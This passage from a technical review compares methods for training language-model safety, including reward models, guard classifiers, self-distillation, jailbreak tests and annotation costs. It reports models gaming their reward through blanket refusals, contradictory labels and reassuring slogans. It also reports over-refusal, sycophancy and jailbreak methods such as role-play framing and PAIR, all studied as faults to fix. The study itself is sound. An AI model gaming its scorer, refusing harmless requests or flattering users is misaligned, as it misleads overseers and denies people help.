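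2. For each safety prompt, it put the relevant policy in the system prompt, and the model wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model that could read the policy filtered the results.
4. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts and ran SFT, so that the model learned to recall the policy without seeing it.
5. It then ran reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring new answers.

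No person wrote or labelled an answer. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts, and that it reached the ceiling of many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. But this is weak evidence for the method, because o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training. Steps 2 to 4 also closely resemble ThinkSafe, except that they use a policy instead of an instruction to refuse, so some of the improvement is due to SFT.

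Safe-completion training, which follows the same steps but rewards helpfulness within the limits of the policy, has been tested in a better-controlled comparison. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. When users had clearly harmful aims, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a hard refusal scores 1 and useful, safe alternatives score 3. Both models went through SFT and reinforcement learning, so the gain came from changing what the models were trained to do.

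### A safety classifier as the reward

A developer without a detailed policy can use a ready-made guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, to supply the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The Qwen team sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and discarded prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since these would give no useful signal. This left 13,700 training examples for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode without reasoning.

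The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness model with score $W$:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,W) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,W) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A refusal usually beats an unsafe answer, but a safe answer that engages with the user usually beats both. To avoid rewarding a model for fooling its own scorer, the team evaluated the results with two other judges. These are the figures without reasoning:

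| Model | Safe (Qwen3-235B as judge) | Safe (WildGuard as judge) | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| With guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| With hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The guard-only model learned to refuse nearly everything, which was the easiest way to score 1. A high refusal rate alone doesn't prove over-refusal, because about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

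The hybrid reward fixed this, although the model's measured safety depends on the judge. WildGuard classified 1.9% of the hybrid model's replies as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The model also lost some ability. With reasoning on, its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

For the painkiller question, the guard-only reward would not distinguish a bare refusal from the full demonstration, and neither would SafeDPO's safety labels. The hybrid reward would, but only if the helpfulness model scored asking about the user's situation higher than giving a page of toxicology information.

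### Use by developers in 2026

In work published in 2026, several leading developers used reinforcement learning after SFT, as in the Gemini and Claude experiments described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports an experiment testing whether a small amount of RL aimed at good behaviour would improve a model more generally. The paper does not describe how OpenAI trains its products.

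The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, along with criteria for a good response to each. In one training run, these conversations replaced 5% of the usual RL data. A second run, with the same amount of compute, used only the usual data.

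Training on the conversations didn't require anyone to write reference responses. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. On two tests of mental health support, it scored 0.479 versus 0.385 on one and 0.519 versus 0.463 on the other.

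This may help explain why Google DeepMind found so little difference between Gemini models with and without RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison model also had plenty of RL but didn't get these benefits. The gain came from a small amount of RL that rewarded the right behaviour, which Gemini's later training may not have included.

### Compute, instability and reward hacking

Online RLHF needs more compute than SFT or DPO because the model generates new replies throughout training. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GRPO was much slower than ThinkSafe. Sampling also takes more compute as models get larger and replies get longer. Meta ran rejection sampling only on its largest Llama 2 model and trained the smaller ones on that model's selected answers.

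Labelling can take much longer than training. Each round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs, or at most 480 GPU-hours over three rounds, while labelling and checking the data took about three weeks per round. Dai and colleagues put the total at around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for equipment, which can be reused. For a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the annotators with a good AI judge would save far more time than switching to a training method that needs less computing.

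The extra work caused by instability is harder to estimate. Mu and colleagues found that results after RL varied so much that they averaged five versions of each model from late in training. The third version of Llama 2's chat model became worse at writing rhyming poems, until Touvron and colleagues added the best answers from earlier versions to the training data. Dai and colleagues mixed the SFT loss into RL training and had people rate several saved versions of the model on a small test set, to pick one from before it started to exploit the scorer. These measures help, but they require a developer to evaluate many versions of a model to produce a final one.

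The most serious objection is reward hacking. Sampling thousands of replies and reinforcing the highest-scoring ones will find good replies, but also whatever the scorer overrates. Examples include Bai and colleagues' reassuring slogans and Qwen's blanket refusals. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the model in training had to label a prompt harmful or harmless and explain why, and it earned reward for word overlap with a reference answer. It learned to score well with contradictory answers, for instance by labelling a prompt harmful and then explaining why it was harmless.

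The most direct remedy for reward hacking is a better judge. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* describes replacing the word-overlap reward with a language model that compared the whole answer with the reference. A mixed reward, like Qwen's hybrid, also helps because a reply that exploits a flaw in one scorer may lose points with another. A developer can also keep retraining the reward model on the latest replies, as Meta did, so that its training data includes new tricks soon after they appear.

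The KL penalty helps less than its prominence suggests, because it measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's replies reassures users that they are valued. Adding that sentence to every reply produces a KL of about $\log 1000$, or 6.9, which gives a penalty of 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model gives a full point for reassurance, training still favors adding the sentence. Doubling $\beta$ would prevent this by raising the penalty above one point, but it would also make it harder to learn good replies that are rare under the reference model.

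Even a sound reward model is least reliable when two responses are hard to tell apart on safety. The safety reward model that Touvron and colleagues trained agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs where the annotators rated one response significantly better, but on only 55.3% of pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. For the painkiller question, such a model could quickly steer training away from replies that give lethal quantities. The remaining replies would then differ mainly in tone and in what they ask the user, and the model would rank them little better than chance. Further training would mostly amplify the reward model's errors, so the developer should stop or find a better judge. If no judge can tell safe replies from unsafe ones, sampling more replies only produces more misjudged ones.

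## The case for self-distillation on the model's own outputs

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same credit. SFT gives the model a separate target at every token, but it trains only on existing text, so it doesn't correct the mistakes the model makes when it generates its own replies.

On-policy self-distillation tries to avoid both problems. The model answers an ordinary prompt, and a frozen copy of the model, given a more helpful prompt, assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The developer needs a prompt that makes the model behave well, but no written answers, preference pairs or reward model.

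### Two questions inside a three-way choice

Choosing between SFT, DPO and online RLHF involves two separate questions: whose responses the model trains on, and whether it gets a training signal for each token or for each whole response. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) classifies SFT as off-policy with a dense signal and reinforcement learning as on-policy with a sparse one. It compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and being told only who won, and learning from another model's text to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation grades each token of the model's own responses, much as a chess engine could grade each of your moves.

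The company doesn't classify DPO, but DPO's place follows from its loss:

| Method | Responses in training | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Written by people or other models | A target at every token |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own, collected before training | A target at every token |
| DPO (basic form) | Fixed pairs from any source | One label per pair |
| Iterative DPO | The model's own, renewed each round | One label per pair |
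| Online RLHF | The model's own, renewed throughout | One score per response |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model's own, renewed throughout | A comparison at every token |

Basic DPO does poorly in the table because it trains on old responses and gets a sparse signal. But the table does not account for signal quality. A clinician's choice between two replies could be more useful than a thousand token-by-token comparisons with a badly prompted model.

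### On-policy consistency training

The clearest version for safety comes from a group at New York University. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, call the frozen copy the teacher and the model in training the student. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer prepares pairs of prompts. The teacher's prompt, $x$, brings out the right behaviour. The student's prompt, $\tilde{x}$, is what a real user might send.
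2. The student answers $\tilde{x}$.
3. The teacher reads $x$ and then the student's answer, and gives a probability for each token the student wrote. It doesn't write anything itself.
4. For each token, the training program compares the two models' log-probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

5. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a high $\delta_t$ and raises that of tokens with a low one. The student then answers new prompts, and the process repeats.

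Suppose the teacher gets the painkiller question with a clinician's guidance, and the student gets only the question. With invented probabilities, the first word of the reply might look like this:

| First word | Where it leads | Student | Teacher | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | "The dangerous amount is..." | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| Taking | The clinician's kind of answer | 0.30 | 0.85 | −1.04 |
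| I | "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Training makes "The" less likely and "Taking" more likely. The average of $\delta$, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.30 × 1.04, or 1.18. This average is the reverse KL between the two models at this position, and it falls to zero when their probabilities match. It is called "reverse" because forward KL weights the average by the teacher's probabilities instead.

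The formula closely resembles the KL penalty in online RLHF. Self-distillation drops the reward, keeps the penalty, and gives the frozen model a better prompt. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as a one-line change to existing reinforcement-learning code. The company calls reverse KL "unhackable" because the student can only score well by writing what the teacher would probably write. That should prevent the student from learning slogans that a reward model overrates, but it won't help if the teacher's own prompt produces slogans.

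### Flattery, jailbreaks and missing warnings

Han and colleagues tested the method on three faults, with three models for each, and compared it with SFT on answers the teacher had written in advance.

The first fault was sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who are wrong. The student saw a multiple-choice question with a remark such as "I think it's B", where B was incorrect, and the teacher saw the question without the remark. The models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy consistency training. They made some of these mistakes even without the remark. Subtracting those leaves 9.7%, 5.5% and 2.4%, so the on-policy method removed about three-quarters of the remark's effect.

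For jailbreaks, the student saw a harmful request inside a story or role-play, and the teacher saw the bare request, which it would normally refuse. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests:

| Model | Requests on which an attack succeeded (untrained / SFT / on-policy) | Mathematics score (untrained / SFT / on-policy) |
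|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 16.9% / 0% | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 0% / 0% | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about SFT's average attack success rate. Its discussion of the results puts the rate at about 5%, but the detailed figures above average 9.6%. Both are well above the on-policy method's rate of nearly zero.

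The SFT version of gpt-oss-20b blocked every attack, but it had lost almost all its mathematical ability, so its perfect record means little. SFT used ten times the on-policy method's learning rate in these jailbreak tests, which may explain some of the loss. The on-policy method also lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by about 22 points.

The last fault, and the closest to the painkiller question, is that models often omit a safety fact they have learned when a user needs it. The teacher's prompt included a fact (for example, that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes) and an instruction to answer helpfully and include the warning. The student's prompt contained only a parent's request for a snack recipe. Training covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. The on-policy method beat SFT on two models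 and matched it on the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

These gains took more time and money than SFT. On sycophancy, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours in total and cost about $50, while six SFT runs took 2.5 hours and cost $9. Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO or RLHF, so their results only support preferring it to SFT.

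### Safety without losing other abilities

ThinkSafe also trains a model on what it writes under a better prompt, but it collects the answers once and then runs SFT. Fu and colleagues tested whether it would work better to generate fresh answers during training and compare the model with a teacher at every token. Their method, OPSA, gives the teacher one instruction to refuse harmful requests and another to help with harmless ones. They trained five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with each method, using the same 40,000 prompts.

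ThinkSafe lowered the models' average score on reasoning and coding tests by 3.5 points, while OPSA lowered it by 0.4. OPSA also scored 4 points higher on a safety measure that combines harmful replies and over-refusal. This gain was largest on small models, at 8.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 5.5 for the smallest Qwen. On Qwen3-8B it was only 0.3, and OPSA's rate of harmful replies was slightly higher than ThinkSafe's. For larger models, the better reason to use OPSA may be that it preserves other abilities.

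The results depended heavily on the teacher's prompt. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions telling the model to refuse. They measured each instruction's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests where adding it changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. On the smallest Qwen model, a mild instruction flipped 11% of answers and a strict one flipped 77.5%. After training on a small data set, the models taught with the mild instruction still gave harmful answers to 73% of requests in the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 5% for those taught with the strict one.

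In the paper's detailed results, the same Qwen model refused 0.3% of one set of harmless prompts after training with the mild instruction and 23.5% after training with the strict one. This contradicts the paper's claim that stronger instructions didn't increase over-refusal. The flip rate doesn't measure this increase because it counts only harmful requests. The strict instruction, like ThinkSafe's, is unsuitable for the painkiller question, and it also forbids offering a safer version of what the user asked for.

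OPSA was less reliable against adaptive attacks. On two of the Qwen models, it blocked every attack that supplied the opening words of the model's reply. But on three of the five models, it did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers. Han and colleagues may have done better against adaptive attacks because their teacher never saw the jailbreak, whereas the OPSA teacher read it along with the instruction to refuse and could still be misled by its wording. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different attackers.

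### When the teacher's corrections stop helping

The teacher has to continue from whatever the student has already written. If the student's answer begins "The dangerous amount is about", even a well-instructed teacher may assign a high probability to a number, so the most harmful token in the reply gets little correction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EOPSA* by letting the teacher take over unsafe answers at different points. The more the student had already written, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety.

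They also found that much of the signal was unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total KL, and 71% of those tokens were things such as punctuation, common words and task-specific vocabulary. A prompt about safety changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions, and the student learns both.

Liu and colleagues therefore start with short answers and allow longer ones as the teacher becomes able to correct them. They train only on tokens linked to a safety decision, such as a switch from "The" to "But" where the model stops complying. This uses about 2% of the tokens and halves the sampling. They report better safety and reasoning than from training on every token. However, they choose these tokens using a list of words related to refusal and risk, which would probably miss the difference between a cold and a caring answer to the painkiller question.

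### Training from a written policy

Developers often have a safety policy before they have any examples of how to follow it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher the policy as extra context. A strong model such as GPT-5.4 uses the policy to generate requests that would violate it. The student and teacher each answer every request, and the developer keeps the requests where the student assigns a much higher probability to its own answer than to the teacher's, because these are where the policy changes the model's behaviour most. Training then uses reverse KL on the student's new answers.

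The study is especially useful because it includes online reinforcement learning. The researchers ran GRPO with a reward model that could read the policy, and SFT on safe answers written by the model that had generated the requests. These are averages over three models of 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 24.9% | 94.3% | 40.1 |
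| Policy in the prompt, no training | 11.6% | 78.8% | 40.1 |
| SFT | 5.8% | 78.3% | 35.3 |
| GRPO | 5.5% | 82.5% | 39.8 |
| Self-distillation | 4.9% | 89.7% | 40.5 |

Self-distillation was only slightly safer than GRPO, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts. That advantage might not hold if GRPO were trained with a better reward, because the earlier experiments with rule-based and hybrid rewards showed that over-refusal under reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the developer scores refusals.

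The trained models also did better than the same models with the policy in their prompt, even though the teacher is essentially such a model. This may be because the teacher only has to respond well to the training requests. The student may then generalize to resist jailbreaks that would have worked on the teacher, and without the policy in its prompt, it may be less likely to treat harmless prompts as harmful.

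### Safety in other languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply when it comes in a language with less training data. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, gave the student a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher saw the same request with an English translation and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training covered four languages and the test covered ten:

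| Method | Attacks that succeeded, Llama-3-8B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-8B | Knowledge test, Llama-3-8B | Cost of response data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 21.2% | 21.7% | 48.2 | – |
| SFT | 8.5% | 17.1% | 17.7 | $650 |
| DPO | 8.4% | 19.5% | 41.5 | $1,200 |
| Self-distillation, teacher's answers | 2.9% | 9.9% | 46.6 | $0 |
| Self-distillation, student's answers | 2.0% | 10.0% | 48.2 | $0 |

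The zero excludes computing and the translated requests, which already existed in public data sets. Even so, both versions of self-distillation beat SFT and DPO on safety without anyone writing or buying a response.

The teacher did worse when Qin and colleagues gave it a reference response, a correct refusal, in place of the translation and the reasoning instruction. Attacks on Llama-3-8B then succeeded 11.6% of the time, and the model's knowledge score fell to 18.6. They suspect that the teacher leaked the answer, so the student learned a shortcut instead of safer reasoning. Freezing the teacher also mattered. When they instead moved it 5% of the way towards the student at each update, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 35.5% of the time.

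On Qwen3-8B, training on the teacher's answers worked about as well as training on the student's. An experiment by Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, had a different result. In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) gave a teacher a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on safety prompts, and then tested whether it would object to 50 nonsensical questions. Self-distillation on the student's answers improved the model, but GRPO and self-distillation on the teacher's answers didn't. With one small model and 50 questions, the experiment is too small to outweigh Qin and colleagues' results.

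### What the teacher can't supply

Self-distillation needs a prompt under which the model already behaves well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no new knowledge, and that the training signal gets worse if no prompt brings out the right behaviour. For example, after self-distillation on the teacher's answers, Qwen3-8B still failed on 63.8% of harmful Swahili requests in the multilingual test. Most of these failures were unusable replies (57.1% of requests), and few were unsafe ones (6.7%). The model could reason about the request safely in English but couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili, and neither could its teacher.

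On the painkiller question, the model is more likely to lack judgement. A clinician could write a page of guidance on how to answer, and if the model can follow it, that page could replace thousands of demonstrations. But somebody still has to read the teacher's answers to check whether the guidance worked. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a useful self-teacher takes resources to build and evaluate. Fu and colleagues used a safety classifier to check the answers, but it has the same weakness with bare refusals as ThinkSafe's filter.

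Some evidence suggests that the teacher's extra information doesn't have to be correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned mathematics from a teacher that saw incorrect solutions, and much of the signal came from the teacher's prompt rather than the solution. But those solutions were probably near misses, since they came from problems that the expert model had solved at least once. Mistaken guidance about suicide would be more dangerous because the teacher would act on it. A better prompt also wouldn't settle the psychiatrists' disagreement about asking outright, so whoever writes the guidance has to choose, and the student will learn that choice even if it is wrong.

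## What an annotation budget buys

A clinician might write a page of guidance for a self-distillation teacher in a day. The other methods can need thousands of written answers or comparisons. Developers pay for the time each one takes, as well as for expert review, guidelines, discarded batches, support for annotators who read harmful text, and compute.

### Where the money goes

Writing is the main cost of SFT on human answers. *Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) gives unusually full figures from a small project at Prolific, a company that recruits online annotators, to train a model to answer like a pirate. Ten people rewrote 100 draft answers, taking about two minutes over each. Then 250 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers, with five people judging each pair, and took about 33 seconds per judgement. Writing an answer therefore took almost four times as long as judging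 a pair, even with a draft to start from.

Using five judges per pair eliminated the cost advantage of comparing answers over writing them. The writers earned £0.50 per answer, while at the same hourly rate one judgement costs about £0.14 and five cost £0.69. The team also discarded every pair that split the judges three to two, which raised the cost of each remaining pair. Comparisons are the main cost of DPO with human labels, and the number of judges per pair can matter as much as each judge's pay.

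Sensitive topics add the cost of expert review. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a clinician charges $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes to write a good answer to the painkiller question, or three minutes to check someone else's. Each answer then costs $37.50 to write and $7.50 to check. If every answer needs a check, the developer will pay far more for review than for a general annotator's writing.

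Annotation guidelines are a fixed cost. Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. If two clinicians each spend 20 hours on them at $150 an hour, the developer pays $6,000 however many labels it buys.

Large contracts also include data that the developer will never use. In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, while the two sides are still agreeing on what they want. If it discards the first two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs 50% more. *Lecture 8* calls a contract of this size typical, though the textbook presents it as a smaller contract. The waste falls mainly on preference data, because comparisons of an old model's answers become less useful as the model changes. Demonstrations don't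 depend on which model is current, so a late batch is still usable.

Comparisons also expose annotators to more harmful material. Someone who writes a demonstration reads only the dangerous request, while someone who compares two replies must also read both of them, and either may be harmful. For the hate-speech part of *Dynabench* (2021), a project that collected difficult test examples for language models, researchers hired analysts instead of using crowdworkers and gave them training, support and feedback throughout. A price per label usually leaves out the cost of this support and of replacing people who leave.

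Compute costs much less than human work. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which looks like an arithmetic slip.) Online RLHF needs much more compute, but even there annotation can cost more. The three rounds of Safe RLHF took at most 480 GPU-hours, or $840 at that rental price, against about $70,000 for annotation. Even if a better GPU cost five times as much to rent, annotation would still be far more expensive.

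Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute across the industry in 2024. This probably overstates the gap, because they compare the revenue of the main labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of a few leading models, leaving out failed runs, research and data centres.

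The balance changes when AI models do the annotation, because labels then cost so little that compute becomes a large share of the total:

| Method | Largest cost with human annotators | Largest cost with AI annotators |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Writing, or expert review on sensitive topics | Expert checks on the answers |
| DPO | Comparing, multiplied by the judges per pair | Repeated AI judgements of each pair |
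| Online RLHF | Comparing, repeated as the model changes | Generating and scoring samples |
| Self-distillation | Writing and testing the guidance | Generating samples and running the teacher |

### What the published prices measure

Raghavendra and colleagues took their prices for human work from *Dynabench* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback. Their AI prices are what they paid to have GPT-4o write and score mathematics answers. Newer figures come from Bhatia, from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), and from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which is about labelling hate speech on TikTok.

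| Work | Price each | Date of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | 2021 | *Dynabench* |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | 2023 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| Human preference pair | $1.30 | 2022 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Human rewrite of a draft | £0.50 (about $0.67) | 2026 | Bhatia |
| Human label on a short comment | $0.083 | 2026 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
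| AI demonstration | $0.0023 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| AI comparison | $0.0011 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| AI-made preference pair | $0.01–$0.02 | 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| AI label on a short comment | $0.001 | 2026 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |

The first two rows are poor guides to the cost of safety annotation. The $0.50 to $1.00 is the price of one item in a data set of sentence pairs, where an annotator writes a single sentence and others check it. An answer to the painkiller question is several sentences long and needs clinical knowledge. The $0.67 is an estimate rather than an amount anyone paid. It is based on reading 304 words at Google Cloud's list price of $0.11 per 50 words, and it leaves out annotator training and expert rates. At the same rate, comparing two 400-word answers would cost at least $1.76.

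The $1.30 per sample comes closest to a price for ordinary safety work. Banerjee and colleagues calculated it by taking what a 2022 red-teaming project paid its crowdworkers, $60,000 or more, and dividing it by the number of samples they produced. The crowdworkers were trying to get harmful replies from a model, so their material was at least relevant to safety. The figure covers only their pay.

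Prices for expert safety work are much harder to find. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per expert-quality example, but they apply it to reasoning and database tasks, not safety work. At that price, 600 examples for a database model would cost $60,000, while the compute to train it cost $360.

The cost of AI labeling depends heavily on how many times the judge votes. Banerjee and colleagues generated about 106,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate answers, for $15.56. Choosing the better answers cost $1,052.67 because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote per pair would have cost about $33, but the labels would have been noisier.

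### The budget study

Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in more than 1,000 runs, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget to SFT and the rest to DPO. They also tried KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked good or bad. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and school mathematics.

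With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more preference data. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, performed as well as training on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them for SFT. At $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, the smaller data set would cost about $3,800 and the larger one about $18,400.

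Dropping SFT entirely hurt results, above all in mathematics. The base model often answered with a bare number, whereas the training data showed numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote more steps but often rambled. One answer about the price of a pair of boots repeated the same line until it ended. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They fixed it by spending under 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO, which improved results by 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO had struggled to teach a kind of answer that the model almost never gave, as probably also happened with Manacá's refusals.

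These results don't settle how to divide a safety budget, because none of the four tasks was a safety task. The closest was helpfulness, where GPT-4o judged answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data set and was instructed to prefer those that avoided harmful language. But a single win rate can't separate harmful compliance from over-refusal. The threshold of 1,000 examples may not apply to safety either, since small numbers of refusal examples have greatly changed some models' behaviour. Raghavendra and colleagues also didn't test online RL, so we can't tell from their study whether using the same comparisons to train a reward model would have worked better.

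*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) partly filled the second gap by adding GRPO, on the same four kinds of task. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits scored within 10% of the best split. This near-optimal range was generally wider for larger models, and it carried over from small models to large ones more reliably than the single best split did.

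They advise trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of the range that works. With a tolerance of 5%, this gave an acceptable split for the larger model in 94.3% of cases. An exact ratio therefore seems less important than the earlier study suggested.

A tolerance that is harmless for summarisation could be dangerous for safety. If the best split gives safe answers 99% of the time, a split that scores 10% lower gives them 89.1% of the time, and unsafe answers rise from 1% to almost 11%. A developer following this advice should measure the tolerance in unsafe answers and, separately, in refusals of harmless requests.

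### Spending $10,000

At $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, $10,000 buys 10,000 demonstrations or about 14,900 comparisons. If the developer spends a quarter of it on demonstrations, it gets 2,500 of them and about 11,200 comparisons. The second row below makes written answers ten times as expensive, and the third does the same to comparisons. The last uses the GPT-4o prices:

| Price of a demonstration / comparison | All on demonstrations | All on comparisons | A quarter on demonstrations |
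|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 / $0.67 | 10,000 | 14,900 | 2,500 + 11,200 |
| $10.00 / $0.67 | 1,000 | 14,900 | 250 + 11,200 |
| $10.00 / $6.70 | 1,000 | 1,490 | 250 + 1,120 |
| $0.0023 / $0.0011 | 4.3 million | 9.1 million | 1.1 million + 6.8 million |

At the prices in the first row, the results of the budget study favour the mixture. The 2,500 demonstrations should be more than enough to avoid a cold start, and the comparisons make up most of the data.

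The second row describes a topic where only experts can write the answers but general annotators can compare them. The budget now buys either 1,000 expert answers for SFT or almost 15,000 comparisons. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, SFT alone lost its advantage at about 1,000 examples. The developer would do better to buy a few hundred expert answers and spend the rest on comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they priced written answers at up to ten times as much as comparisons, though the ratio here is about 15. In their tests, putting more of the budget into SFT helped only when the budget was small or a written answer cost much less than a comparison. Wang and colleagues found that the exact split mattered less as written answers became more expensive, so 150 expert answers might do nearly as well as 250.

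The painkiller question probably belongs in the third row, because an expert has to compare the answers as well as write them. The mixture then shrinks to about 1,370 examples, close to the range where SFT alone did best. High expert fees are therefore a reason to buy preference data only if someone cheaper can compare the answers.

At $100 per example, the whole budget would buy 100 expert answers. It would probably make more sense at that price to have experts write guidance and check AI-generated data. They could also edit a model's drafts, as Bhatia's annotators did, which should cost less than having them write answers from scratch.

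In the last row, money is no longer the limit. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or AI-made pairs and compared the results at equal cost. AI-made pairs won or tied at every budget up to $1,000, which bought only 769 human pairs. But most of the benefit of AI-made pairs came from the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs overtook them only at $13,000, and only for helpfulness on two of the three models. Neither task tested safety, where the quality of cheap labels may matter more.

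Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and AI-made pairs nearly always gave worse results than using the better source alone. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of carefully targeted human data would help, which is closer to how a developer would use a clinician.

They also used every preferred answer as an SFT demonstration, so they didn't have to buy demonstrations separately. A safety developer can do this only when the preferred answers are good enough to imitate, unlike the bare refusal in the painkiller pair.

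### Spreading labels with a reward model

Basic DPO applies each label only to the two answers in its pair, while a reward model trained on the same labels can score any number of new answers. If a developer spends $10,000 on comparisons and the reward model scores a million answers during training, the labels cost one cent per scored answer. Paying people to compare the same million answers in pairs would cost $335,000 at $0.67 per comparison.

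Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took this further at Google DeepMind. At each step, their algorithm collected 64 new labels and updated the reward model, which then scored 2,048 answers from the model in training, or 32 for each label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the best version of the algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. At $0.67 a label, that would cut the cost from $134,000 to less than $13,400.

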